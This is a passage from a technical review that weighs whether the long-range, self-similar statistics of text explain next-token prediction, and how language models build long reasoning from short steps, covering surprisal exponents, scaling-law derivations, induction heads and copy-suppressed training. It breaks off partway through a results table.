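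*A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (Montemurro and Degli Esposti, 2025) notes that studies using other ways of turning words into numbers have also found long-range correlation in text, with exponents consistently between 0.6 and 0.8. Shuffling the words lowers the exponent to about 0.5.

### Differences between kinds of text

Eight parts of the Pile had enough long documents to compare.

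| Kind of text | S | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| General web pages | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Court opinions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Most values of H are fairly close together. Code has the highest, which fits earlier findings that programming languages have more long-range structure than natural ones. The mathematics exercises have an H of 0.50, which indicates no long-range dependence. Each document in that set is a list of unrelated questions, such as what the square root of 211,269 is to the nearest integer, so how surprising one question is doesn't help predict how surprising the next will be.

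So the low value comes from the layout of the documents, not from mathematics itself. The low value also shows that H doesn't measure how much reasoning a text requires. One exercise is to work out from two equations whether r is a multiple of 4. The whole set consists of problems like this, which take several steps to solve, yet it has less long-range structure than a collection of web pages.

The exponents also depend on the model that computes the surprisals, so H is not a property of the text alone. Wikipedia's H was 0.62 with the smallest models in the study and 0.74 with the largest version of PaLM 2. For code, H fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79. The medians across all eight sets were steadier, between 0.64 and 0.69 for the twelve models tested, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reasonably call them robust.

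That dependence made H useful for predicting the models' test scores. The researchers gave the twelve models tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and difficult reasoning, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The models' average surprisal per byte of text accounted for about 72% of the variation in their combined scores. Adding H raised this to 89%.

This result is striking because H is calculated after the average has been removed, but it comes from only twelve models in three families, and H was already strongly correlated with average surprisal. More importantly for the scale argument, S, the exponent that measures self-similarity, did not improve the prediction. The improvement came from H, which measures dependence.

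### Whether models write with the same exponents

If training on single tokens teaches a model the structure of language at every scale, its text should have roughly the same exponents as human text. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner tested this with more than 240,000 articles written by three models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and the small Gemma-2B. Each article had a human-written counterpart, which was an encyclopaedia entry, news article, patent, research paper or legislative text. They cut every text to 400 tokens, which makes the estimates rougher, and they warn that the values can't be compared directly with those from 2024.

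Larger base models came closer to human text when they wrote by sampling, but S and H were systematically too high. The exponents also varied widely in articles from all the models and settings, while those of human writing stayed within a narrow range. The content of the prompt mattered more than which model wrote the article. Oddly, S was further from the human value when the prompt contained a summary of the article to write than when it contained an unordered list of keywords.

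A high H suggests poor quality in these articles. An article that repeated one word throughout would have a very high H, because its surprisal would soon fall and stay low. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to rate the articles, it gave lower ratings to those with higher H, and H predicted the ratings much better than average surprisal did.

The 2024 study found a higher H in better models, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study had different models read the same human documents, whereas this one measured what the models wrote. The comparison gives the scale argument some support, since larger models reproduce the statistics of human text better without any training aimed at doing so. But it doesn't show that a model has to get those statistics right to reason.

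### What the exponents leave out

Surprisal discards the content of a text. If "Paris" in one sentence and "seven" in another are equally unexpected, they have the same surprisal. The exponents therefore describe how surprisal rises and falls through a text, not which patterns recur in it.

Long-range dependence in surprisal can arise because some stretches of text are harder to predict than others, even if distant text contains no useful clues. For example, in a document that alternates long passages of legal boilerplate with long lists of surnames, surprisal would stay low throughout the boilerplate and high throughout the lists, and H could easily be well above 0.5. But having read the first list would hardly help anyone predict the names in the second.

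Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, make a related criticism, arguing that the 2024 method mainly captures dependence in a model's prediction errors. They propose measuring recurrence directly. At each position in a text, they list the log probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, then look for pairs of positions where these lists are nearly the same. If the model expects almost the same thing at two points, one could cut the text between them without much effect on what follows. Loosening the standard for "nearly the same" lengthens these cuts from about a word to whole sentences.

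The fraction of pairs closer than a distance ε grows as ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. For well-trained models processing the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, d settles at about 6.5, so halving ε leaves about one in 90 of the close pairs. Shuffled text typically has a dimension above 10, explicitly repetitive text has one below 2, and program code has one around 5.

This is closer to the evidence that would support the scale argument, because the measure uses the model's full predictions and finds similar states both near each other and far apart in the text. But the power law is in the distance between predictions, not in the length of the text. Finding two points with similar continuations also doesn't show that a small pattern reappears as a large one, such as the structure of a paragraph resembling that of the document around it.

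The surprisal measurements also span only 2,000 tokens. Long-range dependence is a claim about all distances, and measurements over this range can't show whether the dependence continues indefinitely or stops after a chapter. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also studied only English. They caution that the results may not hold for very different languages, such as Pirahã, an Amazonian language that by some accounts has no recursive sentences.

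### Long-range correlation without meaning

Values of H around 0.75 are common in nature. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues mention river flow, rainfall, tree rings and internet traffic. A similar value for text is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to language. Two groups have also shown that nonsense produced by people or computers can have such values.

In *Fractal Illusions*, Zeng, Cui and Li (2025) measured the lengths of successive sentences. They removed the punctuation from a Chinese novel, divided it into twenty parts, and asked twenty students to punctuate them at random. H was 0.65 for the original novel and 0.81 for the randomly punctuated version. When they scrambled the Chinese characters first, H was 0.82. In another experiment, 150 students each picked sentences from forty books, and the collected sentences had an H of 0.83. Text that students produced by hitting keys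 at random scored only 0.54, or 0.71 when the researchers also counted commas and similar marks as boundaries.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that long-range correlation in sentence length is not a sign of literary structure. This seems right, but calling their texts "random" is misleading, because H fell to between 0.47 and 0.53 when a computer shuffled the sentence lengths. The students' individual habits probably explain the higher H before shuffling. If one student ends a sentence every few words and the next does so every few lines, joining their sections produces long runs of short sentences and long runs of long ones. This order would raise H above 0.5 even if the text had no meaning.

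Montemurro and Degli Esposti also removed the human habits, by using random noise to order a book's words. They ranked the words by frequency, so that "the" might be 1 and a rare word 5,000, and measured the long-range exponent of the sequence of ranks. Then they generated correlated random noise, with one number for each word position in the book. They put the most frequent word in the positions whose numbers were at one end of the range, the next most frequent word in the positions with the next numbers, and so on. Because the noise drifts slowly, common words gather in some places and rare words in others. By adjusting the noise, they obtained a scrambled text with exactly the original word counts and the same exponent, but no grammar or meaning. The method worked for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Newton's *Principia* in Latin, and a fruit fly chromosome, whose exponent was 0.65.

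Both groups show that an exponent above 0.5 doesn't by itself indicate meaningful structure. But neither group measured surprisal, so their results don't directly refute the 2024 findings. A language model's surprisal would be high almost everywhere in a scrambled Darwin text, and the exponents of that surprisal might be quite different.

The same two physicists, Degli Esposti and Montemurro, then asked in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) whether the exponent captures any of the structure of meaning. They studied 28 books, most of them novels. They removed the 100 most common words and represented the rest as vectors, with related words close together. For each book, they found the twenty directions along which the vectors varied most. In *War and Peace*, one direction runs from "regiment", "infantry" and "cavalry" to "really", "yourself" and "feel".

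They marked the 5% of words furthest along each direction and measured the gaps between them. If the marked words fell at random, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average would be about 0.975. Higher values mean the words come in bursts. The books averaged 1.22, and the words for bodily movement in *War and Peace*, which cluster in the battle chapters, reached 2.02. In all 560 combinations of book and direction, the real text was burstier than its scrambled version with the matching exponent. Both the scrambled texts and the fully shuffled ones averaged almost exactly the random value.

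Removing the common words could have weakened the scrambled texts' long-range correlation, so Degli Esposti and Montemurro built new scrambled texts that matched the exponent after the removal. These reproduced only about 2% of the extra clustering in the real books.

This result partly supports the scale argument, because meaning does have long-range order, which Degli Esposti and Montemurro could still detect between words 100 places apart. But a single exponent for a whole text captures almost none of that order, at least when the exponent is calculated from word frequencies. Clustering also differs from self-similarity. When a chapter about a battle is full of military words, keeping track of the topic is useful to a model, but the clustering doesn't make the chapter a larger version of a sentence about a battle.

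### From the statistics to next-token prediction

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues present self-similarity and long-range dependence in language as established, but they are much more cautious about what these properties explain. Their title says only that fractal patterns "may" illuminate the success of next-token prediction, and they "hypothesize" that models become good at capturing patterns on many scales for two reasons. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for the nuances of meaning.

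Their first reason is that the patterns in a paragraph reflect those in the whole text, so learning short patterns can help with broader ones. The exponents support this reason least. Internet traffic is self-similar too, and engineers have used that fact to decide how much memory network equipment needs. They can use it to work out how big large bursts of traffic will be relative to small ones, but learning to predict the next second of traffic isn't enough to predict the next hour.

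The second reason is that text has detail at every scale, so a model can't predict the next token well from the current sentence alone. It also has to follow the argument and the writer's broader intent. This reason is more convincing, but it doesn't require self-similarity. A reader of a detective story benefits from remembering a clue from page 8, whether or not the story's chapters resemble its sentences. If anything, this reason suggests that large patterns contain information that small ones lack.

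Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran one experiment on whether long-range structure matters for learning. If it does, training on longer stretches of text might improve a model even on tasks with short prompts. They trained three models with a billion weights each on stretches of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on longer stretches brought no overall improvement. They report this as a negative result, but the test was weak. All three models scored about 26% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, so they had little ability that longer training texts could improve.

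A later experiment is more favourable. Alabdulmohsin and Zhai (2025), in *Recursive Inference Scaling*, reasoned that if language has similar patterns at every scale, the same layers of a network should be useful at every scale. They split a model into two halves and ran the first half several times on its own output before passing the result to the second. Each extra pass uses more computation, so they trained these models on less text to keep the total computation equal. The design still beat an ordinary model of the same size, along with more than 55 other ways of reusing layers. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, accuracy rose from 46% to 50%. The design also helped models that match pictures with captions.

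Alabdulmohsin and Zhai found no advantage when they tried the same thing with models that only classify images. They describe vision as lacking self-similarity, and take the contrast as a sign that the gain for language probably comes from its fractal structure.

That comparison is doubtful. Natural images, which are full of coastlines, clouds and trees, are well known for having similar statistics at different magnifications. The image models also learned a different task, labeling a whole picture instead of predicting its next piece. Self-similarity also doesn't explain why repeating the first half of a network works better than repeating all of it. Reusing layers evidently helps with language, but it might help with any text that takes several similar steps to interpret, whether or not its surprisal follows a power law.

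## How short-range patterns combine into long reasoning

Surprisal measurements describe texts, so they can't show whether a model's long reasoning consists of shorter patterns. Models learn word pairs before coherent passages, but that order has a simpler explanation than long reasoning being made of short patterns.

### More text, longer patterns

A model can exploit a correlation between distant tokens only if the correlation stands out from chance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used this fact to calculate how far back a model can usefully look. Some pairs of tokens occur n places apart more often than chance would produce, but this excess shrinks with distance, roughly as n^(−β), where β depends on the text. In a sample of P tokens, luck also makes some pairs look too common or too rare, and this noise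 shrinks as P^(−1/2). The longest usable distance, n*, is the one at which signal and noise are equal:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The researchers measured a β of 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and 0.94 for a set of Wikipedia articles. With a β of 0.88, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text.

They then predicted how fast a model's loss should fall. The more context a model can use, the less uncertain the next token is, and this uncertainty approaches a floor as n^(−γ). They estimated γ at about 0.33 for the stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia. Putting n* in place of n gives:

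loss − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Training on ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the loss above the floor for the stories and about 28% for Wikipedia. To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on both collections and LLaMA-style models on the stories, with a new model for each amount of text. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The prediction depends partly on the models, because γ comes from the losses of those trained on the most text, but the researchers adjusted nothing to fit the curves they were predicting.

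They also measured how well the models predicted a token from contexts of different lengths. After rescaling, the learning curves for these lengths nearly coincided. On the stories, a model learns to use four times as much context in much the same way, but needs about 11 times as much training text. This is a kind of self-similarity in how models learn, not in how an argument or a plot is put together.

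In the theory, models learn long patterns later because their signal is fainter, and this would happen even if long patterns were unrelated to short ones. The order of learning is therefore weak evidence for the scale argument. The experiments also reached a usable distance of only a few tens of tokens, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

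If it does hold, then with β close to 1 the usable distance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of text. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, point out that learning reasoning traces of 100,000 tokens this way would take about 10 billion tokens of text directly relevant to the task. Pretraining collections contain around 10 trillion tokens, but only a small fraction are worked reasoning about any one kind of problem. That is a long extrapolation from a few sentences, but it suggests that models don't learn long traces whole.

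### Linking facts that never appear together

The idea that models could assemble such traces from pieces is older. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's country pages name capitals and its city pages describe climates, but a country page seldom describes its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the page on Paris.

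In terms of probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

The probability of C given A is a sum over the possible values of B. Suppose A makes B 90% likely, and C is 80% likely with B and 10% likely without it. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. Someone can work this out without having seen A and C together.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. They trained a small transformer on examples that each contained only a neighbourhood of related variables, so certain pairs never appeared together. The transformer estimated probabilities for those pairs much more accurately when it first wrote out values for intermediate variables that it chose itself. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help.

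Intermediate steps also helped little when each training example showed nearly all the variables. When the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the transformer never learned reliable steps that it could link together. So step-by-step inference helped only when the training data contained the right short-range relationships but left out the long-range ones.

### Reasoning as a path through short contexts

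Nadgir and colleagues extend this idea to whole reasoning traces. They assume that the last c tokens determine which tokens can validly come next. Each context of c tokens is then a node in a de Bruijn graph, and each edge appends a token and drops the oldest one. With c = 2, adding "sat" to "the cat" leads to "cat sat". A reasoning trace is a path through this graph from a starting context to one that contains an answer. Because a trace has to end, they remove edges until no path can loop.

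The simplest graphs have contexts of one token. Take traces that count from 0 to 6 in steps of 1 or 2, such as 0, 1, 3, 5, 6. The last number always determines what may come next. The graph has 7 nodes and 11 edges, six for steps of 1 and five for steps of 2, and there are 13 paths from 0 to 6. Suppose a model trains on just four of them:

- 0, 1, 2, 4, 6
- 0, 2, 3, 5, 6
- 0, 1, 3, 4, 6
- 0, 2, 4, 5, 6

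These four paths contain all 11 edges. A model that has learned the edges can also write the other nine paths, including 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which is longer than any path in its training. As the graph gets larger, the number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges. The graph for counting to 20 in the same way has 39 edges and 10,946 paths.

Nadgir and colleagues prove three theorems about graphs of this kind. The first limits how many traces a learner has to see. A path counts as covered once each of its edges has appeared somewhere in the training traces. If the traces are a random sample of all the paths, covering 95% of the paths takes, on average, no more than 20 traces per edge, or at most 780 traces for counting to 20. A missing edge matters only in proportion to the share of paths that use it, and an edge that many paths use is unlikely to stay missing for long. If the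 share is q, the chance of missing the edge in t traces is (1 − q)^t, and q(1 − q)^t adds up to exactly 1 over all values of t, whatever q is, so each edge adds the same limited amount to the total.

According to the second theorem, in some graphs the number of edges becomes vanishingly small compared with the number of paths as the vocabulary grows. With 20 tokens and contexts of two, the formulas give at most 4,200 edges and more than 600 million paths. According to the third theorem, traces of five steps or fewer are enough to include every edge in the same graph, although its longest path has at least 34 steps. A learner that has seen only short traces can therefore have seen every edge it needs for much longer ones.

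The first theorem holds for any graph without loops, but the other two are about graphs whose nodes the researchers put in a favourable order, so they tested small transformers on graphs in random order. The number of training traces a transformer needed to reproduce 95% of the paths was proportional to the number of edges, at about seven traces per edge. In the most extreme case, the training traces made up about one in 100 billion of all the paths. The standard was lenient, because a path counted as reproduced if the transformer gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

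In another test, the researchers disguised the traces by swapping tokens for one another, using a different set of swaps for each block of 4, 8 or 16 positions. The underlying graph was unchanged, but the same step now looked different depending on where in the trace it occurred. A learner that worked out the disguise would have needed no more examples than before. The transformers needed more, in line with the larger number of edges visible in the disguised text. They had learned the visible transitions but missed the simpler structure underneath, as critics of language models would expect.

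The theorems also don't explain how a model finds the path to the right answer. They concern valid paths that end in some answer, whether or not it is the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task in which transformers couldn't choose the correct first step, even though the prompt contained every link needed to trace the path.

### Restating the equation

For harder tasks, the last few tokens are usually not enough to continue from. But a model can make them enough by regularly writing down where it has got to. Nadgir and colleagues tested this on equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. They trained versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 50,000 solved equations each. One version learned to restate the equation after every operation:

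- Subtract 10 from both sides: −4(2x + 13) = −132
- Divide both sides by −4: 2x + 13 = 33
- Subtract 13 from both sides: 2x = 20
- Divide both sides by 2: x = 10

A second version learned to list the same operations without the equations, and a third to give the answer immediately. On new problems, the first version, which restated the equation, got 97.3% right. The second got 58.7%, hardly better than the third's 56.4%. The greater length of the first version's traces doesn't explain the difference, because the result was nearly the same when the researchers cut its training to about 24,500 problems, so that it saw no more text than the second. The first version's accuracy also held up on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training, and fell clearly only on longer ones.

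The same habit made the model fragile. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it or work around it. When they did this at 30% of the steps, the version that restated the equation solved 190 of 1,000 problems, while the version that listed operations solved 428.

To find out why, the researchers gave each version a correct partial solution followed by an equation from a different problem. The version that restated the equation after every step tended to ignore the earlier work and simplify the new equation correctly. It relied almost entirely on its latest equation, so a mistake there carried into everything that followed. The version that listed operations depended less on its own steps. Even without the inserted equation, 16.6% of its correct answers came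 with incorrect working. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that it was recognising patterns across the whole problem instead of deriving the answer.

Some of the fragility may just come from unfamiliar fractions. The problems all had whole-number solutions, but dividing both sides by 5 at random can produce an equation like 64/5 = −12x/5 − 44/5. Unlike the model that only lists operations, the model that restates equations has to write this out correctly, though it probably saw few equations like it in training.

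A second task gives better evidence that the content of the restatements matters. The model read stories in which people move objects and don't always see each other do it, then answered questions such as where Nicholas will look for the harmonica. Versions of the model that recorded who was where and what they believed after each event got 86.6% right. Versions that repeated each event with a note on its immediate effect got only 43.8%, though their traces were roughly as long. Short traces of about 38 tokens that picked out the key sentences got 69.4%. A long trace therefore helps little if the information for the next step is still scattered through it.

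Nadgir and colleagues use "pattern recognition" for predictions that draw on a lot of context, and "step-by-step reasoning" for predictions that need only a little. Many critics would swap these labels, since they associate pattern matching with reacting to the last few words. On Nadgir and colleagues' account, short-range prediction makes a long derivation reliable, provided the recent text contains a complete summary of the problem so far.

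But the individual steps can't be memorised word pairs, because the test equations required a model to divide both sides correctly for combinations of numbers it had not seen. Each step must be at least a template, and is probably a learned procedure. The theorems explain how a model can combine such steps once it has them, but not how it learns to carry out a step on unfamiliar numbers.

### How much of its own reasoning a model needs to see

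Commercial models don't restate the whole problem at regular intervals, so it isn't obvious that their traces work this way. Nadgir and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, by restricting their attention to the prompt and a limited number of recent tokens. The table shows how much recent text the smaller model needed to reach 75% of its normal accuracy. The last column shows the share of normal accuracy it reached when it saw the same number of tokens picked at random from its earlier reasoning.

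| Test | Recent tokens needed | Average length of correct traces | Accuracy kept with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 70 | over 992 | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 400 | over 4,027 | 2% |
| Graduate-level science | 900 | over 6,054 | 27% |

The larger model needed the same number of tokens or fewer on each test. With a window of about a tenth of the average trace, both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy in school mathematics and 80% in competition mathematics. In science, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%.

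The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it looks, because a model without the word it has just written will have trouble finishing its sentence, regardless of which earlier tokens its reasoning depends on. A fairer control would keep the last sentence or two and choose the other tokens at random.

A limited window also doesn't fully hide older text. A token at the edge of the window may already carry information about earlier tokens, and later tokens can pick up that information in the next layer. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* that each layer could in theory extend the model's reach by another window, but that the total reach in practice is closer to one and a half windows. A model with a 400-token window may therefore be able to use information from about 600 tokens.

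Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, closed this loophole. They let a model write a fixed number of tokens, then deleted everything except the prompt, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan), and the second half of what it had just written. The model then processed this text from scratch, so information from the deleted part survived only if the remaining words expressed it. With 8,000 tokens at a time, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as with its full trace, even though it hadn't been trained to work this way. Two larger models, with 30 and 120 billion weights, kept nearly all their accuracy with 16,000 tokens at a time.

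These windows are much longer than those in the Qwen3 experiment, and the models did poorly with very short ones. With 2,000 tokens at a time, the R1 models hardly ever finished. Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task on which the method would fail and chose crosswords, where a solver has to remember the words already in the grid. The larger models did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids, where there is more to remember.

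Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar exception in programming. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights usually did well when it could see only the prompt and the latest 4,096 tokens, but on coding problems it needed at least 16,384 to match its normal performance. It would begin a function, then write thousands of tokens of reasoning in the comments, and by the time it returned to the code, the beginning of the function was probably out of view. It also needed the prompt, because without it the model eventually lost track of which problem it was solving.

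These experiments support the idea that much of a long reasoning trace is a chain of shorter pieces, each of which depends only on the question and some recent work. They don't show that every task breaks up this way, and the amount of recent work required ranges from less than a paragraph to many pages.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested models on written reasoning whose words had been shuffled. The text regained its effect on the models' answers when blocks of two or three neighbouring words were kept together, even with the blocks out of order. Wikipedia text on the same topic had almost no such effect. So a model can get much of the benefit of a finished trace without following its steps in order. This doesn't mean that a model could have written the trace out of order. A reader can use an intermediate result such as "2x = 20" wherever it appears in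 a finished trace, but whoever writes the trace has to derive that result first.

### Patterns inside patterns

A chain puts short steps end to end, whereas the fractal analogy suggests small patterns nested inside larger ones, which are nested inside still larger ones. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studied how models handle this kind of nesting.

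A sequence might contain three kinds of chunk, abc, bca and cba, in random order. The token after c is a in bca but b in cba. An induction head that copies the token after any earlier c will often be wrong, because the earlier c must come from the same kind of chunk. The researchers then added another level by arranging the chunks into larger repeating units. They chose the tokens at random from the models' vocabularies, so familiarity with English was no help.

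Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 3 billion weights learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads first attended to any token that had followed an earlier c, then gradually attended more to those from matching chunks. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

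The induction heads depend on other heads, which Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads. These pass information forward from the preceding tokens, so that each token's vector reflects the chunk it belongs to. When the researchers switched off a single context-matching head in one model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for those from the right kind of chunk.

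Information about the larger units also appeared in later layers than information about the chunks. This is some of the most direct evidence that a trained model recognises large patterns by way of smaller ones, since the researchers damaged one part of the process and saw the next part fail as expected. However, they did this for the chunks and didn't separately show that recognising the larger units depends on recognising the chunks.

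The same kind of induction head works on ordinary sentences. When a text has mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco and then says that the writer liked the Alamo, a plain induction head at the next "San" attends about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one that adapts to context attends more to "Antonio". The same preference appeared across 32 prompts of this sort.

In all these tasks, the model continues a pattern whose pieces are already in the prompt. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model could use the same mechanism to discover an abstract relationship from a few examples. They also didn't study models that write out their reasoning.

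### Why a chain is not a fractal

The nested sequences are the closest thing here to a fractal, because the researchers built every level with the same rule. Solving an equation instead takes separate operations, such as subtracting 13, dividing by 2 and factoring, and the whole solution isn't a larger version of any of them. A model has to learn each kind of step in such a chain, and it gains from being able to combine them in an enormous number of ways.

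A chain also has a natural scale, whereas a fractal is self-similar and has none. In school mathematics, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models stopped improving once they had access to about 150 to 180 recent tokens, which Nadgir and colleagues take as a rough indication of how much earlier text a single step requires. If a fixed number of recent tokens determined what comes next, correlations would normally fade so fast that the exponent H, measured over long enough distances, would be 0.5, but the median for ordinary documents is 0.70. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns reasoning traces with the question always in view and the second concerns whole documents. But they describe different kinds of order, so the self-similarity of language isn't evidence that reasoning is a chain, and reasoning could be a chain without it.

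This narrows the scale argument's second premise to the claim that long reasoning consists of shorter steps. Whether the conclusion follows then depends on what the model relies on to carry out those steps. Damaging a model's ability to divide both sides of an equation would break every derivation that uses division. Removing its knowledge of common word pairs would break those derivations only if the model relies on that knowledge to divide.

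## Suppressing short-range copying

The scale argument's conclusion, that suppressing small patterns would also remove general reasoning, relies on the unstated premise that nothing survives the loss of what it is built on. This is true only of some kinds of building. Masons build a stone arch on a wooden frame and can remove the frame once the arch can stand, but they can't remove the stones. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call pattern matching an ingredient of intelligence, which could mean that it is like the frame or like the stones. For a language model, "built on" has at least three possible meanings.

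On the training reading, a model needs the small patterns while the larger ability forms, but perhaps not afterwards. To test this, researchers have to train a new model with the small patterns suppressed from the start and see whether the larger ability still appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that switching off a component in a finished model, after the ability has formed, shows that the component is necessary at that stage of training, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop.

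On the run-time reading, the larger ability uses the small patterns every time it operates, so ablating them in a trained model is the right test.

Removing short-range copying might damage reasoning only because the same weights serve both, even if neither ability depends on the other. Researchers can test for this by blocking only the copying operation inside a component and leaving the rest of it running. If the model can still reason after the block, but not after the whole component is removed, shared weights are the likely explanation.

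Nearly all the relevant experiments suppress one small pattern, the copying of something already in the prompt. Models copy this way mainly with induction heads.

### How an induction head works

Take the text "Mr Zorn waved. Mr", and count each word and the full stop as one token. The second "Mr" is the fifth token, and the model has to predict the sixth. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

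1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Zorn" now also contains the information "preceded by Mr".
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the current token, "Mr", and looks for an earlier position that carries the record "preceded by Mr". It finds "Zorn".
3. The induction head copies the identity of that token to the current position, which raises the probability that the model writes "Zorn" next.

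A standard transformer with only one layer can't do this, because the later head uses the earlier head's output. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, and isn't a stored table of word sequences. An induction head is a small learned procedure for exploiting short-range patterns in the prompt. By contrast, a model learns from its training text that "butter" often follows "peanut", and can use that the first time "peanut" appears.

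Researchers usually find induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a string of random tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends, from each token in the repeat, to the token that followed it the first time. This measure is called the head's prefix-matching score. A forum post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*, warns that heads identified this way in large models may not use the simple two-step mechanism, even though they share its name.

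### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They included looser versions of the copying rule, in which a head matches similar tokens instead of identical ones. For example, a head that treats one French noun as similar to another could help continue a list of French words and their English translations.

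Part of the evidence from Olsson and colleagues was that, in transformers of many sizes, induction heads formed suddenly early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models developed in-context learning they otherwise never gained, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models, switching off the induction heads also removed much of the in-context learning.

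They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but as mainly correlational for large models.

Some evidence suggests that induction heads also take part in elementary logic. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) reports that they play a crucial role when a small model determines whether A → E follows from rules such as A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, given in scrambled order. This makes sense, since one would follow the chain by finding what came after A, then what came after B, and so on. The result supports the run-time reading, at least for a task in which every link is in the prompt.

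The timing evidence is weakest in how it measures in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues defined it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Later tokens are easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur, and induction heads are good at copying these repetitions. The measure could therefore jump when copying appears, even if no other ability improves at the same time.

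### Training a model that gains nothing by copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested the training reading directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text, but for one of them they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

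HAPAX leaves a token out of the training loss if it and the token before it have already appeared side by side in the same stretch of about 2,000 tokens. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat", the last "cat" is left out because "the cat" has occurred before. The later occurrences of "the" still count, since "saw the" and "and the" are new pairs. The model still receives every token as input, but its loss is the average surprisal of only those that count. The rule left out 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%. HAPAX suppresses copying within a text, but the model can still learn short-range patterns such as ordinary word pairs, because a common pair like "of the" counts the first time it occurs in each stretch.

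The rule removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model not to copy, which matters for interpreting the results. A token counts toward the loss only if it has not followed the previous token before. If the example had ended in "and the bird", an induction head that promoted "cat" or "dog" would have increased the loss.

The suppression worked, though not completely. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random, to test whether having less to learn from explained the drop. This model scored 93.5%. By the end of training, at 19,900 steps, the HAPAX model had partly recovered, but its accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix-matching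 score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict.

The researchers then gave the models 34 abstractive tasks, in which the answer has to come from somewhere other than the prompt. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask for the match to Egypt. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score points by copying it. The researchers therefore ran every task a second time, leaving out examples with the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

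| Tasks | Standard, ordinary model | Standard, HAPAX | Answer excluded, ordinary model | Answer excluded, HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
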